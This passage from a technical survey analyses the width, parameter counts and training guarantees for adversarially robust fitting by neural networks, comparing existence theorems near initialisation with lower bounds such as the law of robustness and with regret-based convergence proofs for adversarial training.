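The difference has two sources at any given input x. One is the neurons that switch on or off. A neuron can switch only if its starting value w_r·x + b_r is within R/m^(2/3) of zero. Starting values are typically of size 1/√m, so the chance of this is of order R/m^(1/6). About R·m^(5/6) neurons can therefore switch, and each changes the output by at most m^(−1/3) × R/m^(2/3) = R/m, so together they contribute at most R²/m^(1/6), up to a constant. The count depends only on the starting weights, so it covers every network in the neighbourhood, even one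 chosen with full knowledge of the random draw.

The other source is the starting output, which g leaves out. Because the output weights have random signs, the terms in this output mostly cancel, and their sum is typically of size m^(−1/3). The proof allows it to be as large as m^(−1/6), which is m^(1/6) times the typical size. A sum of this kind exceeds its typical size by a factor t with probability about exp(−t²), so the output exceeds the allowed size with probability about exp(−m^(1/3)). The switching count fails with a smaller probability, exp(−m^(5/6)), so the starting output determines the exponent in the theorem.

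The unusual output scale balances the same two terms. Zhang and colleagues note that output weights of size m^(−1/3) optimise their bounds. For a general size m^(−s), the switching error is of order R²·m^(s−1/2) and the allowance for the starting output is m^(−s/2). Lowering s reduces the switching error but increases the allowance, and the two powers of m are equal at s = 1/3.

So far we have fixed the input x before drawing the random weights, but an attacker chooses x afterwards. If each of a million inputs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, a typical draw of the weights would leave about 100 bad inputs for the attacker to find. The failure probability at a single input must therefore be small even when multiplied by the number of inputs.

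There are infinitely many inputs, so the proof places a net over them, a finite set of points such that every input lies within 1/m of one of them. Such a net has roughly m^d = exp(d ln m) points. The chance that the bound fails anywhere on it is at most

exp(d ln m) × exp(−m^(1/3)),

with constants set to one. Since m^(1/3) grows much faster than ln m, this is tiny as soon as m^(1/3) clearly exceeds d ln m. At d = 784, the two are equal at about 1.3 × 10¹³ neurons. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the figure is about 10¹⁵. The paper's appendix states the condition as m ≥ c·d³ and leaves out the logarithm, which at d = 784 is worth a factor of about 28,000.

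Analyses of ordinary training had a failure probability of about exp(−poly(ln m)) at a fixed input, which was enough because they needed the bound only at the n training points. If the failure probability were exp(−(ln m)²), for example, a union bound over the net would work only if ln m exceeded d. At d = 784, the width would have to exceed e⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁴⁰.

The argument must still cover the inputs between the points of the net. The real network is continuous, and over a distance of 1/m its output changes by at most about m^(−1/3) + R/m. The linearised network's output jumps wherever the input crosses a boundary at which some neuron switches on or off at initialisation. However, a step of length 1/m from a point of the net crosses the boundaries of only about √m neurons, and each jump is at most R/m, so the jumps add up to at most about R/√m, which is smaller than the error already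 allowed.

On every perturbation set, f* is within ε/3 of the label, the linearised network is within ε/3 of f*, and the real network is within ε/3 of the linearised one once the width is large enough. The loss is therefore at most ε at every allowed perturbation of every training point.

The agreement bound requires a large width even for a modest radius. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, then R²/m^(1/6) ≤ ε/3 requires m^(1/6) ≥ 3,000, or about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons with the constant set to one. Much of this width comes from the choice of initialisation. The small output weights make the starting output negligible, but the mirrored initialisation of the kernel theorem achieves this with output weights of any size. With mirrored pairs and output weights of size 1, the error from switching neurons is of order R²/√m, so the same R and ε would require only 3,000² neurons, or nine million.

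### How large the radius and width become

This construction needs a radius far larger than 10. Zhang and colleagues give no numerical example, so the figures below come from putting n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 1.225, ρ = 0.05 and d = 784 into the proof's upper bounds, with all unspecified constants set to one.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Separation γ | 1.38 |
| Degree of q | 296 |
| Bound on the coefficients of q | 10⁵³⁴ |
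| Radius R | about 10⁶³² |
| Width for the linearised network to match f* | about 10²³⁴⁵ |
| Width for the real network to match the linearised one | about 10⁷⁶⁰⁰ |

Setting the constants to one favours the theorem by keeping R small. The constant c in the formula for H is raised to the power j, so at degree 296 a value of c = 2 would add another 89 digits to R.

Much of the size comes from loose bounds in the proof. Eremenko and Yuditskii's formula shows that the degree could be about 75. At that degree, a classical inequality of V. A. Markov keeps the coefficients of a polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] below 10²⁹. With these two changes, R would fall below 10⁴⁰ and the largest of the required widths below 10⁵⁰⁰. This would remove thousands of digits from the width but still leave it far larger than that of a real network.

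The result improves how the width scales with dimension. For MNIST images, 10⁷⁶⁰⁰ is larger than the 10⁷⁸⁵ that the explicit formula of Gao and colleagues gives when its data constant is set to one, though that constant contains the dependence on n and on the separation. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. Their formula gives a number with more than 150,000 digits, while the figure of 10⁷⁶⁰⁰ stays the same, because only the much smaller requirements of the net and of the sample average depend on d.

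### Polynomial for a fixed separation

The abstract of the paper describes the width as polynomial, and this is correct if γ is held constant. Substituting the formula for D into the coefficient bound gives

2^(6D) = (48n/ε)^(144 ln 2/γ) ≈ (48n/ε)^(100/γ).

For a fixed γ, this coefficient bound is a power of n/ε. At γ = 1.38 the exponent is roughly 72, so doubling the number of training points multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10²¹. The width grows with the twelfth power of R and is roughly the thousandth power of n/ε.

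The bound is exponential in 1/γ, and γ shrinks with the separation. If the closest two training points were 0.5 apart instead of 1.225, with the same ρ, γ would be 0.2. The degree would rise above 2,000 and the coefficient bound above 10³⁶⁰⁰. A single close pair in the training set is enough to cause this, so the small fraction of close neighbours in CIFAR-10 matters.

Zhang and colleagues say this dependence is the main thing to improve. They would also like the requirement to return to the ordinary one, polynomial in 1/γ, as the perturbation size ρ goes to zero, but their construction does not achieve this. With no attacker, γ is δ² = 1.5 and the degree is 272, hardly less than the 296 needed for ρ = 0.05. Nearly all of the degree therefore comes from fitting the data with separate caps rather than from robustness.

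For small ρ, part of the difficulty comes from the choice of polynomial. The proof approximates the sign function equally well on both sides of the threshold, but the inner products that the polynomial must map to 1 lie in a tiny interval next to z = 1. At ρ = 0 this interval is the single point z = 1, and a stretched and rescaled Chebyshev polynomial of degree 11 is enough to achieve accuracy ε/(3n) on all other training points. For general ρ, a polynomial designed for the angles between inputs should need only a degree of order ln(n/ε)/(δ − 2ρ). This would replace 1/γ in the exponent with δ/γ, which helps when δ is small but leaves the bound exponential.

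### Later work

No later paper appears to have removed the exponent 1/γ. In the closest follow-up, *A Sublinear Adversarial Training Algorithm* (2024), Gao, Qin and colleagues aim to reduce the computation in each training step. They use a shifted ReLU, which stays at zero until its input exceeds a threshold, and reuse the polynomials above. Their existence theorem still requires a width of poly(d, (n/ε)^(1/γ)).

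One intermediate claim in that paper looks wrong. With output weights of size m^(−1/5), the paper allows each neuron to move by K/m^(3/5) and states that the real and linearised networks then agree to within K²/m^(1/10). Counting the neurons that switch gives K²·m^(1/10) instead, which grows with the width. The existence theorem should still hold, because its construction moves each neuron only by order m^(−4/5), and the agreement improves with width for moves that small.

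*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) makes more progress on what happens as ρ goes to zero, in a somewhat different setting. It studies two-layer ReLU networks and an attacker who may change every input coordinate by a small amount. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron in turn, containing all values the neuron can take under attack. Training then lowers the loss at the worst end of the output range. If that end has the correct sign, no attack within the limit can change the classification. The paper proves that training reaches zero error in this certified sense at a width polynomial in n, d and 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix adapted to the intervals.

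However, the permitted perturbation is at most of order p²λ₀²/(d^2.5·n³), where p is the allowed failure probability. With n = 50,000, d = 784, p = 0.01 and λ₀ and the constants set to one, this is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ per coordinate, for inputs that range up to 1. The theorem gives no guarantee for larger perturbations at any width. A network that fits the data is continuous, so it always tolerates some small perturbation, and this result is close to that trivial case. For perturbations between this size and realistic ones, no known theorem gives a width polynomial in the separation as well as in n and d.

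Zhang and colleagues' third open problem is to extend the construction to deeper networks. The nearest recent result, in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, covers ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. At a width polynomial in the number of training points and layers, the trained network's predictions stay close to those of its limiting kernel throughout a bounded region of inputs. This is a deep counterpart of the agreement step, but the caps still have no such counterpart for arbitrary well-separated data.

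The enormous widths come from requiring the weights to stay near their random initialisation. If the weights may take any values, *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that a width of order log n is enough to fit n points robustly, with a perturbation size that does not shrink as n grows. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that, when ρ is small relative to the distance between differently labelled points, a robust fit needs no more parameters than an ordinary one, up to the precision of the known bounds.

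## How many parameters any robust fit requires

The constructions so far give widths that guarantee a robust network exists near initialisation. Lower bounds give a number of parameters below which some data sets have no robust fit, whatever the weights, so they also apply near initialisation. The largest of these bounds are of order nd parameters, for n training points in d dimensions. With n = 50,000 and d = 784, nd is about 39 million.

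### Why perturbation balls raise the VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. A class that can fit every labelling of n points therefore has a VC dimension of at least n. For ReLU networks with p parameters in H layers, the VC dimension is at most of order H·p·log p. Four-layer networks with order n parameters can fit any n points, so ordinary fitting is possible with a VC dimension of order n log n.

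Gao and colleagues prove that robust fitting needs more. They consider classes that can fit every labelling of every n points more than 2ρ apart, with the correct label on the whole ball of radius ρ around each point. Any such class satisfies

VC dimension ≥ Ω(nd).

If an architecture has a robust network near some random start for each of these data sets, the bound applies to it.

The factor d arises because two balls can fix the labels of d points. The points lie a short distance t from a point c, one along each coordinate axis, and each can be labelled +1 or −1. The hyperplane through c whose normal vector is the list of labels separates the +1 points from the −1 points, and each point lies t/√d from it. A ball of radius ρ sits on each side, almost touching the hyperplane at c. Because balls are nearly flat at small scales, each ball contains all the points on its side if t is below 2ρ/√d.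 A classifier that is correct on both balls is therefore correct on all d points. With n training points we can build n/2 such clusters far apart, which gives nd/2 shattered points.

In this argument the two balls nearly touch, so the attacker can cover almost half the distance between differently labelled points. Let r = 2ρ/δ, where δ here counts only pairs with different labels. A robust fit of every data set is possible only for r < 1. *The Cost of Robustness* works out what happens at smaller r. The balls are then further from the hyperplane, and each pair can capture only about 1/(1 − r²) points, so the bound becomes

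VC dimension ≥ Ω(n/(1 − r²)) for r ≤ √(1 − 1/d).

For d = 784, the factor reaches its full value of d only when r ≥ 0.9994. At r = 0.5 it is 4/3. For the values used in the previous section, δ = 1.225 and ρ = 0.05, r is about 0.08 and the factor is 1.007. The VC-dimension argument therefore implies almost no increase in the number of parameters needed for robustness at realistic perturbation sizes.

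The VC-dimension argument also gives a weaker bound on the number of parameters in deep networks. With one hidden layer, a VC dimension of nd requires about nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. In deep networks, the VC dimension can grow like the square of the parameter count p, so the same argument gives a lower bound of only √(nd), or about 6,300. Depth does reduce the count this much for ordinary fitting. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, fit n points with about √n parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) explains that VC bounds are weak here because they use only the fact that the class shatters one set of n points, whereas a class that can memorise any data set has to shatter every such set.

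*The Cost of Robustness* also gives a lower bound that does not use VC dimension. Suppose the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes have one label and the origin has another. If the first hidden layer has m < d neurons, its weight matrix sends some directions to zero, and the network cannot distinguish inputs that differ only along those directions. At least one of the d unit vectors lies within √(m/d) of the subspace of such directions. An attacker who moves that vector and the origin by ρ each can close a gap of up to 2ρ, so a robust network needs m ≥ r²d. This bound is about five neurons at r = 0.08 and nearly d neurons as r approaches 1.

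### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use a stricter notion of robustness. They ask for a small Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input anywhere. Let τ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability over the data, every function f in a class with p parameters whose mean squared training error is below τ² − ε satisfies

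Lip(f) ≥ c · (ε/τ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore requires order nd parameters, and a constant L requires order nd/L².

The proof is short when the labels are random signs. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every Lipschitz function of them is usually close to its average. Gaussian vectors and uniform points on a sphere do in high dimension. A function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by order 1 with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit random signs, it must do so on a constant fraction of the n points, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters of bounded size behaves like e^p separate functions, ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits the data is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least of order nd/L².

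Each assumption matters. Without label noise, the true function could itself be smooth and belong to the class, and a small class would be enough. The bound on the size of the parameters is also necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law. For one hidden layer, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes this bound for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink along a hyperplane, and kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a kink sharper than 2L, so large weights do not help. The result is

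Lip(f) ≥ c · ε · √(n / (m log(mnd/ε))),

so a smooth fit of noisy labels needs about one neuron per training point. Ordinary fitting needs far fewer: for generic points with two labels, order n/d neurons are enough, or about 64 in the example with n = 50,000. Shmalo also gives a ReLU network of width 2n that fits well-separated data in high dimension with a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

The factor d depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves a weaker lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, for inputs in an arbitrary bounded region. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studies inputs with heavier, exponential tails. The original rate still holds while p is at most of order n, up to logarithms. For larger p, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant weakens to order n√d/p, and Peter shows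 that this rate is tight for some distributions when p is a large enough multiple of n. The bound would then guarantee only that a smooth fit needs at least n√d parameters, or 1.4 million in the example.

The law does not directly bound the adversarial loss, since a network can be flat on every perturbation set and very steep between them. Protecting the sign of the output at ρ = 0.05 also does not require a Lipschitz constant of order 1. If the network fits labels of ±1 exactly, a constant of 20 is small enough, and the law then requires only nd/400 parameters, or about 98,000.

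Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, then nd, the number of training images times that dimension, is between one and ten million. That is the right order of magnitude, but the effective dimension is a guess, and the law concerns training error and smoothness, while the experiments measured accuracy on new data.

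Order nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit when the inputs are at least distance 1 apart. Bubeck and Sellke use the function

f(x) = Σ_i y_i g(‖x − x_i‖),

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. The n(d + 1) coordinates and labels of the training points specify it completely. Zhang and colleagues' sum of caps is a function of the same kind, so 39 million numbers describe their target too.

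### Whether models near initialisation can meet the law

A lower bound of order nd does not guarantee that a particular kind of model becomes robust at that size. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, examine two kinds of model after ordinary training, with no attacker. In a random-feature model, the hidden weights keep their random values and training changes only the output weights. Their NTK model is the linearised network, started from zero output. They measure the sensitivity at a fresh input z,

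S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖,

which approximates how much the output can change, per unit of relative change in z. A robust model has a sensitivity of order 1.

The random-feature model fails at every width. Its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons it has, provided the labels are noisy, n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), and the activation has a non-zero average slope on Gaussian inputs. For the NTK model with an even activation, such as σ(z) = z², they prove instead that

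S(z) ≤ O(log m · √(nd/p)),

which matches the law up to the logarithm. In their simulations, the sensitivity of the NTK model kept falling with width for z², but for tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. A difference was still visible on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The NTK result suggests that staying near initialisation need not require many more parameters. Its estimate of the smallest kernel eigenvalue implies that the fitted weights lie within a radius R of order √n. But the theorem requires n to be at most of order m, and m at most of order d, so it does not apply to MNIST, where n = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels. It also requires an even activation function, which excludes ReLU. Finally, the theorem shows that the gradient is small at a typical new input, but this does not bound the worst loss in the perturbation set of every training point,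 so it does not establish a low L_rob.

### Robust networks with freely chosen weights

Several recent papers construct networks, with weights chosen by hand, that keep the label constant on every perturbation set. In *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024), the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ρ, and δ is the smallest distance between two differently labelled training points, measured by their largest coordinate difference. For each training point, the network computes the label minus a penalty. The penalty is zero on the point's own perturbation set and cancels the label before the input reaches the perturbation set of any differently labelled point. The output is the largest of these n values. The network has 2n + 1 layers, a width of 3d + 1 and about 12nd non-zero parameters, or 470 million in the example.

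This count stays the same for every r below 1. As r approaches 1, the weights grow like 1/(δ − 2ρ), because the penalty must rise within a shrinking gap. Similarly, *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* shows that width d + 6 is enough for every r < 1 under Euclidean perturbations, with a depth of order nd·log(d/(1 − r)). The width in Zhang and colleagues' construction is exponential in 1/γ, and γ is at most δ²(1 − r), so their bound grows much faster as the perturbation sets approach each other.

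Yu and colleagues show that for any width below d, there is a data set that no network of that width can fit robustly at some r < 1. With a single hidden layer, even n neurons are too few for some data sets with five or more classes. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* shows that at a fixed width k < d, the largest r achievable on every data set shrinks like n^(−2/k), up to factors that depend on d. Its impossibility result has such a large constant that for n = 50,000 it rules out only widths of 1 and 2.

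*The Cost of Robustness* gives the most detailed parameter counts for Euclidean perturbations. Any architecture that can robustly fit every data set has at least order

(r² min{n, d} + 1)·d + min{1/√(1 − r²), √d}·√n

parameters. Apart from logarithms and the d parameters needed to read the input, √n parameters are enough for r ≤ 1/(5n√d), and n·d²·r⁴ are enough for r above 1/(5√d). Between these ranges the count is n·d^(1/4)·r^(1/2), but those networks may fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. An attacker could search for that part, so they are not robust in the sense used here. The published abstract of *The Cost of Robustness* adds that the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms at every r when d is at least comparable to n.

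### The gap

The table uses n = 50,000, d = 784, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.08 where these matter, and drops unknown constants and logarithms.

| Result | Where the weights may lie | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a robust fit (*The Cost of Robustness*) | Anywhere | 5,000 parameters |
| Sufficient for a robust fit (*The Cost of Robustness*) | Anywhere | 1.4 million parameters |
| Necessary for a smooth fit of noisy labels (Bubeck and Sellke) | Anywhere | 39 million parameters |
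| Sufficient at every r < 1, coordinate-wise attacks (Yu and colleagues) | Anywhere | 470 million parameters |
| Sufficient, quadratic ReLU (Gao and colleagues) | Near initialisation | 10⁷⁸⁵ neurons |
| Sufficient, sum of caps (Zhang and colleagues) | Near initialisation | 10⁷⁶⁰⁰ neurons |

The known sufficient sizes near initialisation exceed order nd by hundreds or thousands of orders of magnitude. None of the lower bounds uses the distance from initialisation, so we cannot tell from them whether networks near initialisation need to be this much larger or the proofs are loose. Gao and colleagues' general width, R⁴/ε², depends strongly on the radius R. If R = √n were enough for a robust fit, the width would be n²/ε², or 2.5 × 10¹¹ neurons.

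The small hand-built networks also do not show that a robust network of similar size lies near a random start. The network of Yu and colleagues has 100,001 layers, and its weights encode the coordinates of the training points. These weights are very different from a typical random draw, and rescaling or reordering the neurons would not bring the two close together.

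## From existence to a claim about training

The convergence proofs use the robust network W* from the existence theorems only for comparison, and adversarial training itself does not use it. The proofs show that the average loss over the training steps is at most slightly higher than the robust loss of W*. So if W* has low robust loss, training also reaches low loss, though possibly at quite different weights.

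### Online gradient descent and regret

In online learning the loss function changes at every step. At step t the learner has weights W_t, an opponent picks a loss function L_t, and the learner incurs the loss L_t(W_t) and then updates the weights. The opponent may look at W_t before choosing. The regret after T steps is the learner's total loss minus the total that one fixed choice W* would have incurred:

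Regret = Σ_t L_t(W_t) − Σ_t L_t(W*).

Online gradient descent uses the update W_(t+1) = W_t − η∇L_t(W_t), where η is the step size. If the losses are convex and η is well chosen, the regret grows only like √T, whatever the opponent does, so the regret per step goes to zero.

Gao and colleagues first connected this theory with adversarial training of wide networks. At step t, the attack replaces each training input x_i by some x̃_i in its perturbation set. With these examples held fixed, their average loss is a function of the weights alone:

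L_t(W) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_W(x̃_i), y_i).

At the current weights, L_t(W_t) is the attacked loss L_A(W_t). The gradient step in adversarial training also holds the adversarial examples fixed, so it is exactly an online gradient step on L_t. The argument therefore doesn't need Danskin's theorem, and it holds even if the adversarial examples change discontinuously with the weights.

### Deriving the bound

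Let D be the Euclidean distance from the initial weights W_0 to W*, and let G be the greatest length of any gradient during training. One update changes the squared distance to W* as follows:

‖W_(t+1) − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η ∇L_t(W_t)·(W_t − W*) + η²‖∇L_t(W_t)‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents. The loss ℓ is convex in the network's output, and near initialisation the output is almost linear in the weights, so L_t is convex up to a small linearisation error ξ:

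L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ ∇L_t(W_t)·(W_t − W*) + ξ.

Solving the first equation for the inner product and substituting gives

L_t(W_t) − L_t(W*) ≤ (‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_(t+1) − W*‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2 + ξ.

When we sum this over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel and at most D²/(2η) remains. Dividing by T bounds the average of L_A(W_t) by the average of L_t(W*), plus D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ξ.

The remaining step is the one specific to robustness. The attack chose x̃_i to raise the loss of W_t, but x̃_i still lies in B(x_i). The loss of W* at that point is at most its worst loss anywhere in B(x_i), so L_t(W*) ≤ L_rob(W*) at every step. Hence

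(1/T) Σ_t L_A(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ξ.

A reference network that fits only the unaltered inputs would not be enough, because its loss on the attacked examples could be high.

With output weights of size 1/√m, a W* within radius R has D ≤ R, so the second term is at most R²/(2ηT). If the loss and the activation have slopes of at most 1, then G ≤ 1. With η = ε and T = R²/ε², the two middle terms sum to at most ε. In the scaling of Zhang and colleagues, D² is at most R²/m^(1/3) and G² is at most m^(1/3), so a step size of ε/m^(1/3) gives the same number of steps.

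For example, if R = 10, η = 0.1 and we ignore ξ, each update reduces the squared distance to W* by at least 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.01 whenever the loss of W_t exceeds that of W* on the same examples by more than 0.1. The squared distance starts at no more than 100, so within 10,000 steps training must reach weights whose attacked loss is within 0.1 of L_rob(W*).

### The convergence theorems

The theorems differ mainly in how they control the linearisation error, which determines the width. The last column sets unknown constants to one.

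| Theorem | Network | Projection | Width, in order of magnitude | Steps | Width for R = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | ReLU, H trained layers | Yes | R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and at least d² | R²H²/ε² | 7 × 10²⁰ for H = 2 |
| Gao and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | Smooth activation, one hidden layer | No | R⁴/ε² | R²/ε² | 10⁶ |
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorem 5.2 | ReLU, one hidden layer | No | (R²/ε)²⁴, and at least n⁸ | R²/ε² | 10⁷² |

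Both theorems of Gao and colleagues guarantee, with high probability over the initialisation, that

min_t L_A(W_t) ≤ L_rob(W*) + ε,

where W* is the most robust network in the allowed ball. Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the average of L_A(W_t) instead of the minimum, and it holds for every W* in their per-neuron neighbourhood. It also lists a third lower bound on the width, (Rn/ε)^(24/11), but this is never the largest of the three.

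For the smooth two-layer network, ξ is of order R²/√m, which explains the width R⁴/ε². In the deep ReLU network, many neurons can switch on or off, and the error falls only like R^(4/3)H^(5/2)/m^(1/6), up to a logarithm. Bringing it below ε requires a width of R⁸H¹⁵/ε⁶ times a power of log m, and the theorem raises each exponent by one to cover the logarithm. The proof also bounds the combined distance over all H layers by R/√m, but that is the bound for a single layer, so the exponents of H should be somewhat higher. Since greater depth only increases the width the theorem requires, the theorem cannot explain any benefit from depth, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

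The linearisation must hold at every input that an attacker might choose. For deep networks, Gao and colleagues show this by treating a small change of input as a small change of weights. If an attacker moves x slightly to x′, a small change to the weights of the first trained layer would give x the same hidden values that x′ has under the actual weights. Earlier bounds for one fixed input held throughout a neighbourhood of weights, so they also hold for all inputs close to that one. Applying them at a finite net of inputs then covers the whole sphere.

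Combining these results with the existence theorems gives an absolute guarantee, rather than one relative to the best robust loss in the ball. For smooth two-layer networks whose kernel space contains a robust function, a width of order R⁴/ε² is enough for adversarial training to reach L_A ≤ ε. For ReLU networks and data with separation γ, Theorem 4.1 of Zhang and colleagues guarantees the same at a width of poly(d, (n/ε)^(1/γ)), after about R²/ε² steps. Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks has no matching existence theorem. Zhang and colleagues object that its bound may be useless, since the best robust loss in the ball could be large.

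The known requirements are much larger for training than for existence. In the earlier CIFAR-10-sized example, with R of about 10⁶³², the existence of W* required a width of about 10⁷⁶⁰⁰. The regret theorem requires about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ neurons and 10¹²⁶⁶ steps.

### Staying near initialisation without projection

The derivation assumes that W_t stays where the linearisation is accurate. In their theorem for deep networks, Gao and colleagues enforce this by moving the weights back to the nearest point of the ball after every step. The ball is convex and contains W*, so this projection never increases the distance to W*, and the derivation still holds. But this step is not standard in practice, and the algorithm needs R as an input.

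For the two-layer smooth network, the proof has two cases, depending on whether training leaves a ball of radius 3R around W_0. If it stays inside, the regret bound applies directly. If it leaves, the weights' distance from W* has grown from at most R to at least 2R, so the squared distance has grown by a factor of at least 4. A step can increase this distance only if the current loss is close to that of W* or if the linearisation error pushes the weights outwards. Over the whole run, the linearisation error can multiply the squared distance by at most about e ≈ 2.72, so some earlier step must have had loss close to that of W*.

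The same reasoning seems to make projection unnecessary in the deep theorem. Until L_A(W_t) comes within ε of L_rob(W*), every sufficiently small step reduces the distance to W*. That distance starts at D, so the weights stay within 2D of W_0, where the linearisation bounds still hold with larger constants. Gao and colleagues conjecture that projection is unnecessary but do not prove it for deep networks.

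Zhang and colleagues need a bound on how far each neuron moves, because their count of switching neurons depends on it. They get one by adding up the longest possible steps. A neuron's gradient has length at most m^(−1/3), so one step moves the neuron by at most about ε/m^(2/3), and all R²/ε² steps together move it by at most about (R²/ε)/m^(2/3). In units of m^(−2/3), training may therefore move the weights as far as radius R²/ε, even though W* lies within radius R. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these radii are 1,000 and 10.

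This larger radius accounts for most of the required width. The proof requires every neuron to stay within m^(−5/8) of its initial value, and a radius of (R²/ε)/m^(2/3) meets that requirement only if m is at least (R²/ε)²⁴. The threshold m^(−5/8) is convenient but not necessary. Applying the paper's agreement bound directly at radius R²/ε gives a linearisation error of order (R²/ε)²/m^(1/6), which would require a width of R²⁴/ε¹⁸, or 10⁴² instead of 10⁷² in the example.

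### What training is guaranteed to reach

The guarantee holds for some set of weights visited during training, which may not be the final one. If the average of L_A(W_t) is at most 2ε, then at most a tenth of the steps can have a loss above 20ε, but the final step may be one of them. This is a small problem on the training set, because training computes L_A(W_t) at each step anyway and one can keep the weights with the lowest loss. On new data, the stopping time can matter a great deal. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves that in the kernel regime, training until the network fits the data exactly can make the adversarial risk diverge, whereas early stopping is optimal.

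The bound also has different losses on its two sides. W* must withstand every allowed perturbation, but the trained network has low loss only against the attack A used in training. In the extreme case where A returns every input unchanged, all the theorems still apply, but L_A is the ordinary training loss and the conclusion is only that the network fits its data.

The strength of the attack enters in a simple way. If A comes within κ of the worst average loss at the weights W_t, then

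L_rob(W_t) ≤ L_A(W_t) + κ.

An exact attack has κ = 0, and training against it provably reaches a robust network. Nobody has proved a useful bound on κ for projected gradient descent on these networks. The evidence that κ is small in that case comes from experiments such as Mądry and colleagues' repeated restarts. According to Gao and colleagues, protecting a network against a larger family of attacks than the one used in training is an open problem.

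Without a robust W* near initialisation, the bound still holds but doesn't guarantee useful robustness. Suppose the labels are ±1, the loss is the absolute error, and mirrored initialisation makes the starting output zero. The untrained network then has a robust loss of 1. If the best network within radius R has a robust loss of 0.95, the theorem guarantees only that training reduces the robust loss to 0.95 + ε. Increasing R may lower the best achievable loss, but it also increases the required width and number of training steps.

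A robust W* may also exist outside the neighbourhood, and training may find it. The regret bound does not determine whether this happens. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classifies the analyses by Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as lazy-regime results. It cites the negative theorem of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues as a sign that robustness may be incompatible with that regime. If the negative theorem covered the radii at which the existence proofs place W*, it would contradict those proofs, and the convergence theorems would lose their absolute guarantee.

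### Convergence without a reference network

Certified training with interval bounds allows a different kind of proof. For each training point, Wang, Shi and colleagues use a certified margin u_i, a lower bound on the label times the network's output over the whole perturbation set. Training lowers the loss Σ_i log(1 + e^(−u_i)). Each perturbation set contributes only one number to this loss, so the proof has to control n quantities, one per training point, instead of infinitely many, and it can use the technique for ordinary training.

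Let M be the n × n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the margins. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, the margins change at the rate

du_i/dt = Σ_j M_ij / (1 + e^(u_j)).

As long as the smallest eigenvalue of M stays above half its initial expected value λ₀, the loss falls exponentially and every margin eventually becomes positive, which makes the trained network certifiably robust on every training point. The proof shows that training reaches a robust network near initialisation, which establishes that one exists without relying on W*.

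The difficulty is the size of the perturbation. M stays well behaved only while the neurons move very little. Each neuron's speed is at most n/√m, so the time available for training grows like √m. But the time needed is proportional to the initial loss, which also grows like √m. If an attacker may change each coordinate by ρ, a neuron's interval has a half-width of order ρd, and the certified bound puts all m neurons at their unfavourable ends at once. With output weights of size 1/√m, this lowers the margin by about ρd√m. Extra width therefore increases the time needed as fast as the time available.

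With constants omitted and p as the allowed failure probability, the proof's inequalities give

ρ < p²λ₀²/(d^2.5·n⁴) and m ≥ ( d^1.5·n⁴ / (p²λ₀² − ρ·d^2.5·n⁴) )².

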